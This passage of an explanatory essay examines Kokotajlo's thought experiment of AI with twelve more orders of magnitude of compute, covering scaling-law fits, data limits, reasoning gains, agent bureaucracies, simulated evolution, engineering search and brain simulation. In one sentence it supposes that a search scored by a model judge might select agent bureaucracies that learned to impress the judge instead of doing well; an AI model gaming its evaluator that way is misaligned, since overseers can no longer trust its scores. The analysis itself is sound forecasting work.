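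However, a loss of 0.48 would mean a typical probability of 62% for the correct next token. People often have several reasonable ways to continue a sentence, and more computation can't remove the uncertainty about which one a writer chose. The formula doesn't account for this, so its predicted loss falls towards zero. Kaplan and colleagues knew that it had to fail at some point. They calculated that their law for compute would eventually predict a lower loss than their law for data allowed, and estimated that this would happen at about 10^4 petaflop/s-days and a loss of 1.7. They warned that the amount of compute could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. Their central estimate is less than three times GPT-3's compute, whereas Kokotajlo extends the line by a factor of 2 × 10^11.

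In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula with a floor, using the experiments behind their language model Chinchilla:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The other two terms are the reducible loss, which comes from having too few parameters and too little data. For GPT-3, with 1.75 × 10^11 parameters and 3 × 10^11 tokens, the loss is 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.251 = 2.00. For GPT-7, it is 1.69 + 0.0007 + 0.0071 = 1.70. The total falls by only 15%, but the reducible part falls by a factor of 40, from 0.312 to 0.0078.

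Two later fits lead to similar conclusions. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues refitted the formula in 2023 for their work on repeating training data. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered Hoffmann's data points from a published graph and found that his formula did not fit them well. Their corrected version has a higher floor and a reducible loss that shrinks faster as data grows.

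| Fit | Floor | GPT-3 | GPT-7 | Reduction in reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | none | 1.76 | 0.48 | 3.7-fold (whole loss) |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 1.69 | 2.00 | 1.70 | 40-fold |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, 2023 | 1.87 | 2.06 | 1.87 | 94-fold |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 1.82 | 2.01 | 1.82 | 103-fold |

The losses are only roughly comparable across rows because the researchers used different texts and tokenized them differently. All of the fits are also extrapolated far beyond the data. Hoffmann's largest models in these experiments had about 16 billion parameters, and GPT-7 has six million times as many. The estimates of the floor differ by up to 0.18, which is more than twenty times GPT-7's reducible loss under Hoffmann's formula. But under every fit, GPT-7's loss would be very close to that fit's floor.

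The claim about a quarter of the loss is therefore wrong on the later evidence, but this doesn't mean that GPT-7 would be only 15% better. The reducible loss measures how far a model is from the best possible predictor. On Hoffmann's formula, GPT-3 gives a typical passage of 1,000 tokens a probability about 10^135 times lower than an ideal predictor would. GPT-7's probability would be only about 2,500 times lower than the ideal predictor's. Much of what a model still gets wrong at this stage should be rare or difficult, such as the result of a calculation or the next step of a proof. Predicting such tokens with almost no error would require a great deal of knowledge.

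Kokotajlo gave about a 20% chance that the scaling trend would level off within the next six orders of magnitude, perhaps as it had for LSTMs, an older type of network for text. In that case, he put the chance that Amp(GPT-7) would fail at about 80%. The loss curve also flattens as it nears its floor, where the model has nothing left to learn about the next token, even if each doubling of size removes as large a share of the reducible error as before. If the scaling trend itself broke, that share would shrink.

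### The supply of text and video

The fairy gives researchers a trillion times more compute but no more text to train on. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the stock of public human-written text, adjusted for quality and repeated use, at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. GPT-7's 10^17 tokens are about 330 times the central estimate.

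Kokotajlo also includes audio and video. Another 2024 report from Epoch AI, on whether AI training could keep growing until 2030, added images, video and audio and arrived at between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens. Even the top of that range, 2 × 10^16, is a fifth of what GPT-7 needs. The total depends heavily on how many tokens each second of video is counted as. YouTube has said that about 500 hours of video are uploaded every minute, which is 9.5 × 10^12 seconds in ten years. To get 10^17 tokens from that, a model would need about 10,500 tokens per second, or 440 for each frame at 24 frames per second. Some models use several hundred tokens for an image, but one video frame is nearly the same as the next, so most of these tokens would teach the model very little.

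A shortage of data would make the improvement smaller. With GPT-7's parameters and only 3 × 10^14 tokens, Hoffmann's formula gives a reducible loss of 0.037, about 8 times lower than GPT-3's, compared with 40 times lower with the full amount of data. With 2 × 10^16 tokens, it is 26 times lower. The fit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives improvements of 17-fold and 67-fold for these two token counts, and 103-fold with the full amount. So a team limited to human text would still get a large improvement. Training would take only about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, because the compute needed is proportional to the number of tokens, and almost the whole budget would be left for something else.

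Hoffmann et al. also found that GPT-3 and other models of its time had too many parameters for their data. They recommended about 20 training tokens per parameter, while GPT-7 has one. With the same compute, a version of GPT-7 that followed this recommendation would have 2.2 × 10^16 parameters and train on 4.5 × 10^17 tokens, which would make the data shortage about four times worse.

This limit does not apply to games, because OmegaStar can generate new experience for as long as it has compute. A language model can do something similar by writing many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, then training on the correct ones. Writing 10^17 tokens with GPT-3 would take 3.5 × 10^28 FLOP, less than a millionth of the 10^35 FLOP budget. The checking adds real information, but this method works best in mathematics, programming and games, and it cannot supply more historical or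 medical records. The data objection is therefore quite strong if GPT-7 trains only on existing text, but weaker if it also trains on its own checked answers.

### Whether larger models would improve at reasoning

Even a model that predicts text almost perfectly might lack an ability that agents need. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued this in November 2021 in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*. He accepted that the loss would keep falling with more compute and data, but he expected larger models not to be "smart" in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not. He thought it would get easier to make them write text that sounds like the product of abstract reasoning, but that their reasoning would stay weak compared with their other abilities and would achieve little. He allowed that they might one day be parts of a general AI system.

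DeepMind published some supporting evidence the following month. It had trained language models of different sizes, the largest of which was Gopher, with 280 billion parameters. Size helped with many subjects but much less with mathematics, logic and common sense. On some tests in these areas, including high school mathematics, Gopher did worse than smaller models. Carlsmith brought up these results when Kokotajlo asked him whether he expected GPT's trends to continue. They agreed that the loss would probably keep falling for some time, but disagreed about what a lower loss would make possible.

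A forecast about mathematics from the same year shows how inaccurate such extrapolations can be. In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MATH, a collection of problems from school competitions. GPT-3 solved about 5% of them. The researchers calculated that a model would need around 10^35 parameters to solve 40% if accuracy kept rising with size at the same rate. Training a model with that many parameters would take far more than Kokotajlo's 10^35 FLOP. In 2022, Google's Minerva solved 50% with 540 billion parameters.

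Google achieved this by training an existing model further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. It also had Minerva write out its steps, produce many solutions to each problem and choose the most common answer. When Minerva gave only one solution, it scored 34%. Nostalgebraist was therefore partly right, because only enlarging GPT-3 would have been a poor way to improve its mathematics. But the changes that worked were modest, and Kokotajlo lets his researchers make such changes.

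Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers took this further from 2024. According to OpenAI's published curves for o1 and o3, increasing this training by four orders of magnitude raised accuracy on AIME, a difficult American school competition, from about 26% to 88%. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning before the end of 2020 to train language models to write summaries that people preferred, so the general method was available to the researchers in the thought experiment. It is harder to say whether they would have found the version that improves reasoning in the time allowed, but they would have had enough compute for an enormous number of experiments, including many failures.

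These results are strong evidence against the prediction that language models would never become smart in ways that GPT-3 was not. They are weaker evidence that GPT-7's low loss would be enough by itself. That uncertainty matters less for Amp(GPT-7), because its design also includes further training and a search that selects for success at tasks.

### Bureaucracies and evolutionary search in practice

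A structure of many calls works only if the individual calls are reliable. If each step is correct 99% of the time and nothing catches the errors, a task of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 steps almost never does. At 99.9% per step, the figures rise to 90% and 37%. A small improvement in the model can therefore greatly expand what a bureaucracy can do, which is probably the best reason to expect GPT-7 to run one when GPT-3 could not. It would still need ways to notice and correct mistakes, because without them a task of 10^8 steps would fail at any realistic error rate.

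Developers have since built systems that closely resemble Kokotajlo's description, at a tiny fraction of the scale. In June 2025, Anthropic described one that answers research questions. A lead copy of its model Claude divides the question into parts and gives each part to another copy, which searches the web and reports back. The lead copy then combines the results, and a separate step adds citations. On Anthropic's own test, the system did 90% better than a single copy of the lead model, but it used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. So breaking a task into pieces does help, at least for searches that can run in parallel.

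In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. They worked for about two weeks in a shared folder, where each copy claimed a task by leaving a file so that the others would choose something else. Their compiler was 100,000 lines long and could compile the Linux operating system, though the programs it produced ran slowly and it relied on an existing compiler for one small part. The copies processed about 2 billion tokens. One of Kokotajlo's bureaucracies would process 10^11, around fifty times as many. Carlini wrote that he put most of his effort into the tests the agents used to check their work.

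AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, resembles the evolutionary part of the design. It uses language models to propose changes to a program, runs each new version, scores it automatically and builds on the best. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples from its language models, where an earlier DeepMind system needed millions. This suggests that a search guided by a capable model may need far fewer trials than Kokotajlo's 2.5 billion.

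Unlike AlphaEvolve, which improves a solution to one problem, Amp(GPT-7) improves the agents themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in May 2025, is closer to Amp(GPT-7). It is a programming agent that rewrites its own code, including its tools and the way it organises its work, and keeps an archive of versions from which it builds new ones. After 80 rounds, it solved 50% of a set of real software bugs, up from 20%. The underlying language model never changed, just as GPT-7 stays fixed during Kokotajlo's search. This gain is encouraging for the design, but it doesn't show that progress would continue for 1,400 generations, let alone 50,000.

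A search could also change the model's parameters. In an evolution strategy, a program makes many copies of a network with small random changes, scores them, and moves the original towards the changes that did well. The program doesn't have to work backwards through the network, so the score can come from anything, including the success of a whole bureaucracy. Storing a separate set of random changes for every copy takes a lot of memory when the network is large. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* presents a more efficient method called EGGROLL, which builds each set of changes by multiplying two thin matrices. For a layer with 10,000 × 10,000 parameters, the thinnest version stores 20,000 numbers instead of 100 million. The average over many copies can still change the layer in complicated ways. With large populations, this made training about a hundred times faster for models with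 a billion parameters. Evolution strategies are decades old, so researchers in the fairy's world would have had the idea, as well as the compute to use it on much larger networks.

All of these searches depend on fast and trustworthy scores. A program can count multiplications or run a set of tests in moments, but Kokotajlo's search requires judging how well each bureaucracy did over the equivalent of three years, and even the reduced version needs two million of these judgments. People couldn't make that many, so another model would have to. As in OmegaStar's games, the search might then select bureaucracies that have learned to impress the judge.

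The bureaucracies also have an internet connection, but the fairy has not sped up people or the physical world. Even if just one call in a thousand waits a second for something outside, 10^8 calls take 10^5 seconds, a little over a day. At that rate, 1,400 generations would take more than four years and 50,000 generations about 160 years. Most of the search would have to take place in a copy of the internet or a simulated world, so Amp(GPT-7) would depend on how well its makers could build one.

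## Crystal Nights, Skunkworks and Neuromorph: evolution, engineering search and brain simulation

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo offers Crystal Nights, named after a short story by Greg Egan, to readers who suspect that intelligence depends on some unknown ingredient that OmegaStar and GPT-7 would lack at any size. Researchers could look for the ingredient by repeating evolution in a simulation. They would build a virtual planet, fill it with simple creatures whose bodies and minds grow from a digital genome, and let them compete and breed for up to a billion years of game time.

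Skunkworks and Neuromorph are also searches, one for engineering designs and the other for a rough imitation of a brain. All three use the compute to run a huge number of trials, so the outcome depends on how realistic each trial is and how well the search uses the results.

### The computation in evolution

Cotra estimates evolution's computation from the number of our ancestors alive at one time, the operations each nervous system performed, and the years that passed. She takes the average ancestor to be about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm, and assumes that 10^21 of them were alive at any moment. Together they performed about 10^25 FLOP per second, or 10,000 each. A billion years is about 3 × 10^16 seconds, so the total is

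10^25 FLOP per second × 3 × 10^16 seconds = 3 × 10^41 FLOP

Large brains add little to this. Seven billion people together perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, slightly less than the worms, and the human population has been that large for only a tiny fraction of evolutionary time.

Kokotajlo rounds the total to 10^41 and concludes that Crystal Nights would have to be a million times as efficient as nature. The unrounded figure makes it three million. Both figures leave out the simulated environment, because Cotra counts only what nervous systems do. A simulation also has to compute how bodies move, what they touch and what they see. For a creature whose brain performs 10,000 FLOP per second, even the crude physics of a video game would probably take more compute than the brain. For an animal with a brain like a monkey's, the physics would add much less relative to the brain.

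A commenter who works in aerospace doubted that anyone could build a virtual world realistic enough to evolve a transformative AI. Kokotajlo replied that the world doesn't have to be realistic, only complex in the right ways. Its makers could choose laws of physics that take little compute to simulate and that favour intelligence. The commenter accepted this, since people evolved under one set of physical laws and can still learn to play games that follow different ones.

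### How much the shortcuts could save

Kokotajlo suggests four ways to make up the missing factor of a million, and adds that a team of experts would think of more.

The first is to start with advanced creatures, such as land animals that have large brains and reproduce sexually. He expects this to save at least one or two orders of magnitude. It could save more, depending on how many animals the simulation needs. A rat has about 200 million neurons. At 10^4 FLOP per second for each neuron, which is roughly what Cotra's figure for the human brain implies, simulating one rat takes 2 × 10^12 FLOP per second. Simulating a billion rats for 100 million years would take 6 × 10^36 FLOP, which is 50,000 times less than Cotra's total but still 60 times the 10^35 FLOP available. Ten million rats would fit. But nobody in 2020 could write a genome that grows into something as capable as a rat, so the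 researchers would need another way to produce the starting animals.

He would also give the creatures "magic traits". They might come back to life after dying, pass parts of their trained brains on to their offspring, or grow larger brains without needing more food. Inheriting parts of a trained brain would save much of the time each generation spends learning. Growing a larger brain without more food helps less than it might seem to, because the computer still has to simulate every extra neuron. A tenfold saving in compute from all these traits together seems generous.

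A third group of measures would prevent the waste from competition within a species. The researchers could stop an arms race over antler size, raise the mutation rate, or disrupt a species that has stopped improving. Raising the mutation rate helps only up to a point, because most mutations that have any effect are harmful, and a species collapses if they accumulate faster than selection can remove them.

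Selecting directly for intelligence probably saves the most. Kokotajlo imagines a landscape full of monoliths that hand out food to any creature that solves a puzzle, and compares the effect to breeding dogs instead of waiting for wolves to change. A rough calculation supports him. The brains of our ancestors grew from about 400 to 1,350 cubic centimetres in some three million years, or 120,000 generations. If one standard deviation is 10% of brain size, this is a change of about 12 standard deviations, or 0.0001 per generation. A breeder can estimate the change from a simple formula:

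change per generation = heritability × advantage of the selected parents

Suppose a trait is 50% heritable and only the top tenth of the population reproduces. These parents average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so their offspring average about 0.9 above. That is almost 10,000 times faster than our ancestors' brains grew. Breeders can't keep this up for long, because they use up the existing genetic variation and then have to wait for useful mutations. Brain size is also only a rough guide to intelligence. Still, a thousandfold saving is believable for the stages in which animals can already solve puzzles.

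With these figures, the compute needed for Crystal Nights could fall from 3 × 10^41 to 10^35 FLOP, especially if it started with large-brained animals. It is less certain that the creatures would keep improving. In 1990, the biologist Thomas Ray began running Tierra, a system that filled a computer's memory with short programs that copied themselves. Parasites soon evolved, followed by programs that could resist them, but then the growth in complexity levelled off. Later systems of this kind have tended to level off too. The reason may be a lack of compute, since a computer in 1990 performed perhaps 10^15 operations in a year, 10^20 times less than the budget for Crystal Nights. Another possible reason is that a virtual world has to keep giving its creatures new problems, and nobody knows how to design one that does.

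### Breeding chimpanzees

In his exchange with Carlsmith, Kokotajlo illustrated the case for starting late by asking how many chimpanzees a breeding programme would need to produce another species as intelligent as ours. If the answer is less than a trillion, he suggested, Crystal Nights would work, provided it could start with something about as smart as a chimpanzee.

A chimpanzee has about a third as many neurons as a person, so its brain performs perhaps 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Simulating one to the age of ten would take about 10^23 FLOP, and simulating a trillion would take about 10^35, which matches the budget. Human evolution seems to have needed fewer individuals. If 100,000 of our ancestors were alive at a time and a generation lasted 25 years, about 26 billion have lived since our line split from that of chimpanzees some 6.5 million years ago. Selective breeding might need even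 fewer.

Kokotajlo thought OmegaStar could provide the starting point, because it would very likely seem much smarter than a chimpanzee to people who talked with it. Carlsmith objected that building something as smart as a chimpanzee is a huge part of the work, and that if OmegaStar were that capable, researchers would be much less likely to need to rerun evolution. He also rejected conversation as a test, because GPT-3 would plausibly pass it and chimpanzees can't talk. Kokotajlo agreed that general intelligence may be easy to reach from a chimpanzee but hard to reach from GPT-3 or OmegaStar. He kept only the weaker claim that the more ways a system seems smarter than a chimpanzee, the more plausible it is that getting from that system to general intelligence is easy.

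Carlsmith's objection takes away most of what Crystal Nights was supposed to add. Kokotajlo introduced it in case ordinary neural networks were missing a necessary ingredient. If it starts with OmegaStar, it works only if OmegaStar already has that ingredient or can acquire it through further breeding. Starting with worms would make it independent of the other designs, but it would have to make up almost the whole factor of three million.

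### Would evolution succeed a second time?

Even a full rerun of evolution might fail. Shulman and Bostrom, in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), point out that evolution's success on Earth is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that intelligent life arises on only one in a billion planets like ours. Every observer would still live on a planet where it arose, because the other planets have no observers. Researchers would then have to repeat the whole process a billion times on average, which would take 3 × 10^50 FLOP.

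Shulman and Bostrom look for evidence that this selection effect can't explain away, such as the timing of major steps in evolution and abilities that evolved more than once. The effect guarantees that observers' own species is intelligent, but not that they share their planet with clever octopuses, crows and elephants. The last common ancestor of these animals resembled a flatworm, so a good deal of intelligence seems to evolve fairly easily once simple nervous systems exist.

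The last step, from there to human intelligence, has happened only once. Slides by Shulman on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) list three possible explanations. First, human-level intelligence may also evolve fairly easily. Second, the step to it from the level of a chimpanzee, crow or octopus may be hard. Third, the flatworm-like ancestor may have had, by luck, a type of brain that was unusually easy to extend. The chimpanzee argument depends on the second explanation being wrong, because a trillion chimpanzees might not be enough if the step needed extraordinary luck. If the third is right, researchers who design their own starting creatures might choose a type of brain that can't be extended in the same way.

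The amount of computation needed is also very uncertain. Kokotajlo takes a range of 10^38 to 10^51 FLOP from earlier work by the same two researchers. The shortcuts would have to save only a factor of a thousand at the lower end, which looks easy, but a factor of 10^16 at the upper end, and nothing on Kokotajlo's list would save nearly that much.

### Skunkworks: a trillion times more engineering simulation

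Engineers often test a design in a simulation because it is cheaper than building a prototype. Skunkworks makes each simulation a million times more expensive, so that it can be more detailed, and adds an evolutionary search. The search generates 1,000 variants of a design, keeps the best, and repeats this for 1,000 generations:

10^6 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 10^12

In the fairy's world, a complete search would therefore take as much time and money as one simulation takes in ours. A project would use the whole 10^35 FLOP only if one simulation needed 10^23 FLOP, as much as training AlphaStar, and most simulations need far less. If a simulation takes 10^18 FLOP, or about three hours on a machine that runs at 10^14 FLOP per second, the budget would cover 100,000 projects.

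Kokotajlo's example of a successful search is an antenna for Space Technology 5, a NASA mission that flew in 2006. A contractor designed an antenna by conventional methods, while a NASA team used a program that generated shapes, simulated how well each would work, and varied the best. The program's antenna looks like a bent paper clip. Each spacecraft carried two antennas, so the team tested them in pairs on a model of the spacecraft.

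| Pair of antennas | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Both by the contractor | 38% |
| One by the contractor, one evolved | 80% |
| Both evolved | 93% |

The evolved antenna also took about three person-months to design and build, compared with about five months for the contractor's. The result is impressive, but an antenna suits this method unusually well. It is small, physicists know the equations for radio waves extremely accurately, and a program can calculate everything that matters about its performance, whereas many other machines have none of these advantages.

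Simulations also gain detail slowly as compute increases. Many simulations of fluids and solids divide space into small cells and time into short steps. If the cells are half as wide, it takes eight times as many to fill the same volume. The steps usually have to be half as long too, so that nothing crosses a whole cell in one step, and the simulation then needs 16 times the compute. The compute needed therefore grows with the fourth power of the resolution, so a million times more compute makes the simulation only about 32 times finer (32^4 is about a million).

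This could still help a great deal. A simulation with cells one centimetre wide, for example, could use 0.3-millimetre cells instead, so engineers would have to guess less about what happens inside each one. But it is far from enough to simulate a machine atom by atom. Shrinking the cells from one millimetre to a tenth of a nanometre, about the width of an atom, makes them 10^7 times narrower and takes 10^28 times as much compute. Only very small objects could be simulated in atomic detail, including the nanomachines that Kokotajlo thinks Skunkworks might help to design, given the success of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes.

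### Experiments as the bottleneck

The aerospace commenter had a more serious objection to Skunkworks. Many of the problems this engineer deals with are limited by a lack of good experimental data, for example on how liquid propellant sloshes around in a tank in zero gravity. A faster computer doesn't make a simulation based on poor data accurate, and a search will exploit whatever the simulation gets wrong. Gathering the data requires slow work in the physical world, which the engineer thought might take longer than the few years of the thought experiment.

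A NASA presentation about slosh experiments on the International Space Station describes the same problem. It reports that workshop participants agreed on the need for test data. Researchers had run many low-gravity experiments, but these didn't show how the liquid and the spacecraft affect each other. For that, they would have to measure the motion of both accurately and know exactly how the liquid was moving at the start.

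Storey's *A CFD Validation Study Using Artemis 1 Orbital Slosh Test Data* describes such a test, which NASA ran during the uncrewed Artemis 1 mission. The Orion spacecraft fired its small thrusters for ten seconds, drifted for two minutes and then fired them in the opposite direction. The team chose ten seconds because a simulation predicted that the liquid would take longer than that to reach the other end of the tank. In space, the liquid got there while the thrusters were still firing.

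The team's simulation had left out the baffles inside the tank, a kind of mistake that more compute can help correct. Storey's simulation with the baffles used about 1.3 million cells, compared with about 34,000 in his simplified version without them. However, he also shifted the spacecraft's centre of mass slightly and shortened the thrusters' start-up time, because this made the results agree better with the flight. The simulated rotation was extremely sensitive to the centre of mass, even within the published uncertainty. Without the flight measurements, he could not have identified the correct variant, even by running a million of them.

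Kokotajlo largely conceded the point, agreeing that a lack of understanding of real physics could undermine Skunkworks and that nobody could make a perfectly accurate simulation even with the entire budget. He argued that existing simulations are accurate enough to be useful, so better ones should be more useful, but he said he didn't know whether they would be useful enough to be transformative. He had already written in the original post that he wasn't sure Skunkworks would be a big deal. The possible effects he mentions there are mostly particular technologies, and some are harmful, such as making it easier for small countries and private groups to build weapons of mass destruction.

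The engineer's objection applies to only part of engineering. Where the physics is well known and designs can be scored automatically, as with antennas, computer chips or lenses, a vastly larger search would probably find much better ones. It is harder to see how Skunkworks would replace most human work, since it can't decide what to build or run the experiments it depends on. A copy of OmegaStar could do some of this, as Kokotajlo suggests, but then OmegaStar would be the transformative system.

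### Neuromorph's design and budget

Neuromorph starts with a scan of somebody's brain. The scanners of 2020 could not record how all the neurons connect, so the researchers build a simulated brain that matches the scan as closely as possible and fill in the missing details at random, in a biologically plausible way. They run it for a simulated year to see whether it learns anything. It would probably produce gibberish at first, so they vary the connections, the starting state and the rules by which the neurons change, and try again. Kokotajlo doesn't expect the result to have the memories or personality of the person scanned.

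For the cost, he uses a report from 2008 that gives 1.2 million FLOP per second for one neuron in the Hodgkin-Huxley model. These equations, from 1952, describe how currents of charged atoms through a neuron's membrane produce an electrical pulse. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, which comes to 10^17 FLOP per second. A year is 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so one brain takes about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for a simulated year. Kokotajlo rounds this up to 10^25 and runs 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains:

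100,000 × 100,000 × 10^25 = 10^35 FLOP

Without the rounding, the search would use about a third of the budget.

The equations describe how a neuron fires but not how its connections change as the brain learns. Neuromorph depends on the brain learning during its year, so the search would also have to find a good learning rule. Kokotajlo includes such rules among the things the researchers vary. He describes the search as stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks. But it would probably have to rely on scores alone, because working out how each detail contributed to the result would mean tracing billions of time steps backwards through a whole year.

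He argues that there can't be too much to search for, since the human genome, at about 750 megabytes or 6 billion bits, has no room for very complicated wiring instructions. Even this is a lot for a search that learns only from scores. Choosing the best of 100,000 brains gives at most about 17 bits of information, because 2^17 is roughly 100,000. Over 100,000 generations, this adds up to 1.7 million bits, less than a thousandth of the genome. A method that combines the scores of all the brains, as evolution strategies do, can learn much more from each generation. But most of the design would still have to come from the scan and what neuroscientists already know.

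Carlsmith thought that scanning with 2020 technology would reveal little of use that researchers couldn't already get from artificial neural networks. He therefore expected Neuromorph to work almost only if the other neural network designs worked too. Kokotajlo agreed that Neuromorph and Skunkworks were less plausible than his other designs, and that people could have made much the same case for both in earlier eras.

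### The worm objection

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, asked why nobody had done the same with a worm. The nematode *C. elegans* has exactly 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. Shah applied Kokotajlo's method to it, with one simulated day for each worm and 100 generations of 100 worms:

302 neurons × 86,400 seconds × 1.2 × 10^6 FLOP per second × 10,000 worms = 3 × 10^17 FLOP

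At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, this costs about $3. Yet according to a blog post that was seven years old when Shah linked to it, researchers had not produced a convincing simulated worm. He would have expected to hear if they had succeeded since.

Kokotajlo gave Neuromorph the lowest chance of his five designs, though still more than 50%. He replied that Neuromorph is not an attempt to copy a particular brain, and that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron than people. Every worm has the same 302 neurons in the same places, so its genes can give each neuron its own properties. The worm's genome has about 100 million letters of two bits each, or more than 600,000 bits per neuron. The human genome has less than a tenth of a bit for each of a person's 86 billion neurons, far too little to do the same. Human neurons must therefore follow general rules to a much greater extent, so a simulation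 can use fewer types of neuron.

Shah thought this was possible but did not find it very persuasive. Even if the worm were 100 times harder, the experiment would cost only $300. Kokotajlo thought the factor might be as high as 1,000, which would raise the cost to $3,000. He also asked whether anyone had tried the massive search he proposed. Shah answered that researchers had used a genetic algorithm, which is the same kind of search, although probably with less compute than in his calculation. Neither wanted to read the literature to find out more.

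Shah mainly expected the researchers to discover how much of the design was missing. They would have to decide how the neurons connect, which ones receive input from the eyes, whether hormones matter, whether to simulate the body, and whether to start with the brain of a baby or an adult. If they just picked an answer to each question, they would get gibberish forever, and if they searched over all the answers, they would run out of compute. He didn't claim that any particular item would be fatal, but in his experience some detail always turns out to be very hard, and people find out which one only by attempting the project.

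Kokotajlo had heard that neural networks "want to work". He expected that something in such a large search would do about as well as an ordinary artificial network of the same size, and that selection would then improve it. He said Shah's arguments had lowered his confidence, but he still thought the search was more than 50% likely to get beyond that level.

The worm experiment supports Shah. If a test needs only $3,000 of computation and there is still no good simulation of the worm, then researchers lack measurements of how each neuron behaves rather than compute. Many worm neurons don't even produce the pulses that the Hodgkin-Huxley equations describe, and pass on gradually varying signals instead. Kokotajlo is right, though, that Neuromorph has an easier goal than copying an animal, because it only has to find a brain that does well on useful tasks. But this also makes the biology matter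 less. If selection may replace any part of the brain with something that works better, Neuromorph becomes a compute-intensive search for neural networks in general.

### Brain-like models that already exist

Nathan Helm-Burger, a former neuroscientist, argued in the discussion that worms were the wrong comparison, because the worm projects tried to reproduce an animal's exact behaviour, while Neuromorph needs something that works roughly as a brain should. He pointed to existing models of the mammalian neocortex, the part of the brain he considers responsible for general intelligence, and later wrote a post estimating how much compute these models would need.

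The most detailed attempt to simulate the brain was the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland. In 2015 it published a simulation of a small piece of rat cortex, with 31,000 neurons and about 20,000 equations for each one. Spiking neural networks are simpler and model little more than the timing of neurons' pulses. The company Numenta simplifies further, building artificial networks around a few principles that it believes explain the cortex.

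Helm-Burger based his estimates on training half a human neocortex, or 13 billion neurons, for 15 simulated years. He chose half because children who lose an entire hemisphere can grow up with close to normal abilities. He estimated that spiking networks would need about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, around ten times the compute used to train GPT-3. A benchmark in his post suggests the figure could be much higher. A graphics card took about 1,000 seconds to simulate one second of 20 million neurons. If the card ran at its full speed of about 1.2 × 10^13 FLOP per second, simulating half a neocortex for 15 years would need roughly 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Even this is only about one 25-millionth of the 10^35 FLOP budget.

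Helm-Burger was about 95% confident that the Blue Brain approach would lead to general intelligence with twelve more orders of magnitude of compute, and gave the other two approaches about 5% each. He thought the Blue Brain researchers had included every detail that might matter, along with many that didn't. Shah predicted that none of the three would work. He asked why anyone would care about spiking networks if they needed more compute than ordinary ones, and Helm-Burger replied that they would still be available if transformers stopped improving. When Kokotajlo asked him to list the ways Blue Brain could fail and how likely each was, Helm-Burger said he had not yet thought hard about this.

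His confidence is hard to justify without such a list. The Blue Brain researchers tested whether their simulated tissue produced the same electrical activity as real tissue, not whether it could learn a task. A simulation may match that activity and still lack the right learning rule, the right input, or the signals that the rest of the brain sends to the cortex. His estimates do show that the fairy's world would have enough compute to run a brain-like model for years, and many times more than enough for the simpler models.

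### Worm, fly and mouse simulations up to 2026

Researchers have made considerable progress since this exchange. In December 2024, a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence presented BAAIWorm, which combines detailed models of 136 of the worm's neurons with a simulated body in water. They adjusted the connections until the neurons' activity resembled recordings from real worms, and the simulated worm could wriggle towards food. This meets the low standard Kokotajlo had in mind when he spoke of something as impressive as a worm. But BAAIWorm leaves out more than half of the neurons and most of what a worm does, including learning.

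In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues at Princeton showed why the wiring diagram had not been enough. They activated neurons in living worms one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The responses often differed from what the diagram suggested, partly because neurons also influence one another by releasing chemicals into their surroundings.

Results for the fruit fly have been more encouraging. In October 2024, the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult fly's brain, with almost 140,000 neurons and over 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a simulation with very simple neurons that all followed the same rule. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, the simulation correctly predicted many of the neurons that take part in feeding. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body that walked, groomed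 itself and fed. But ready-made controllers turned a few of the brain's signals into leg movements, so the wiring accounts for only part of the behaviour.

Another fly model is closer to Neuromorph. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues took the wiring of the fly's visual system and used gradient descent to set the neurons' unknown properties, training the network only to detect motion. In 2024, they reported that the model's individual neurons behaved much like those measured in real flies. So it is possible to scan the wiring, fill in the rest by training on a task, and get something that works like the original. But this team had an accurate wiring diagram of a small and very repetitive system. Nobody has such a diagram for a human brain, and in 2020 nobody had one for a complete adult fly brain either.

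In April 2025, more than 150 researchers published the wiring of one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, which contains over 500 million connections. In November 2025, the Allen Institute and several Japanese partners presented a simulation of the entire mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku. The simulation had about nine million detailed neurons and 26 billion connections, and it took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second. The researchers had to fill in most of the connections statistically, and the simulated cortex could not learn.

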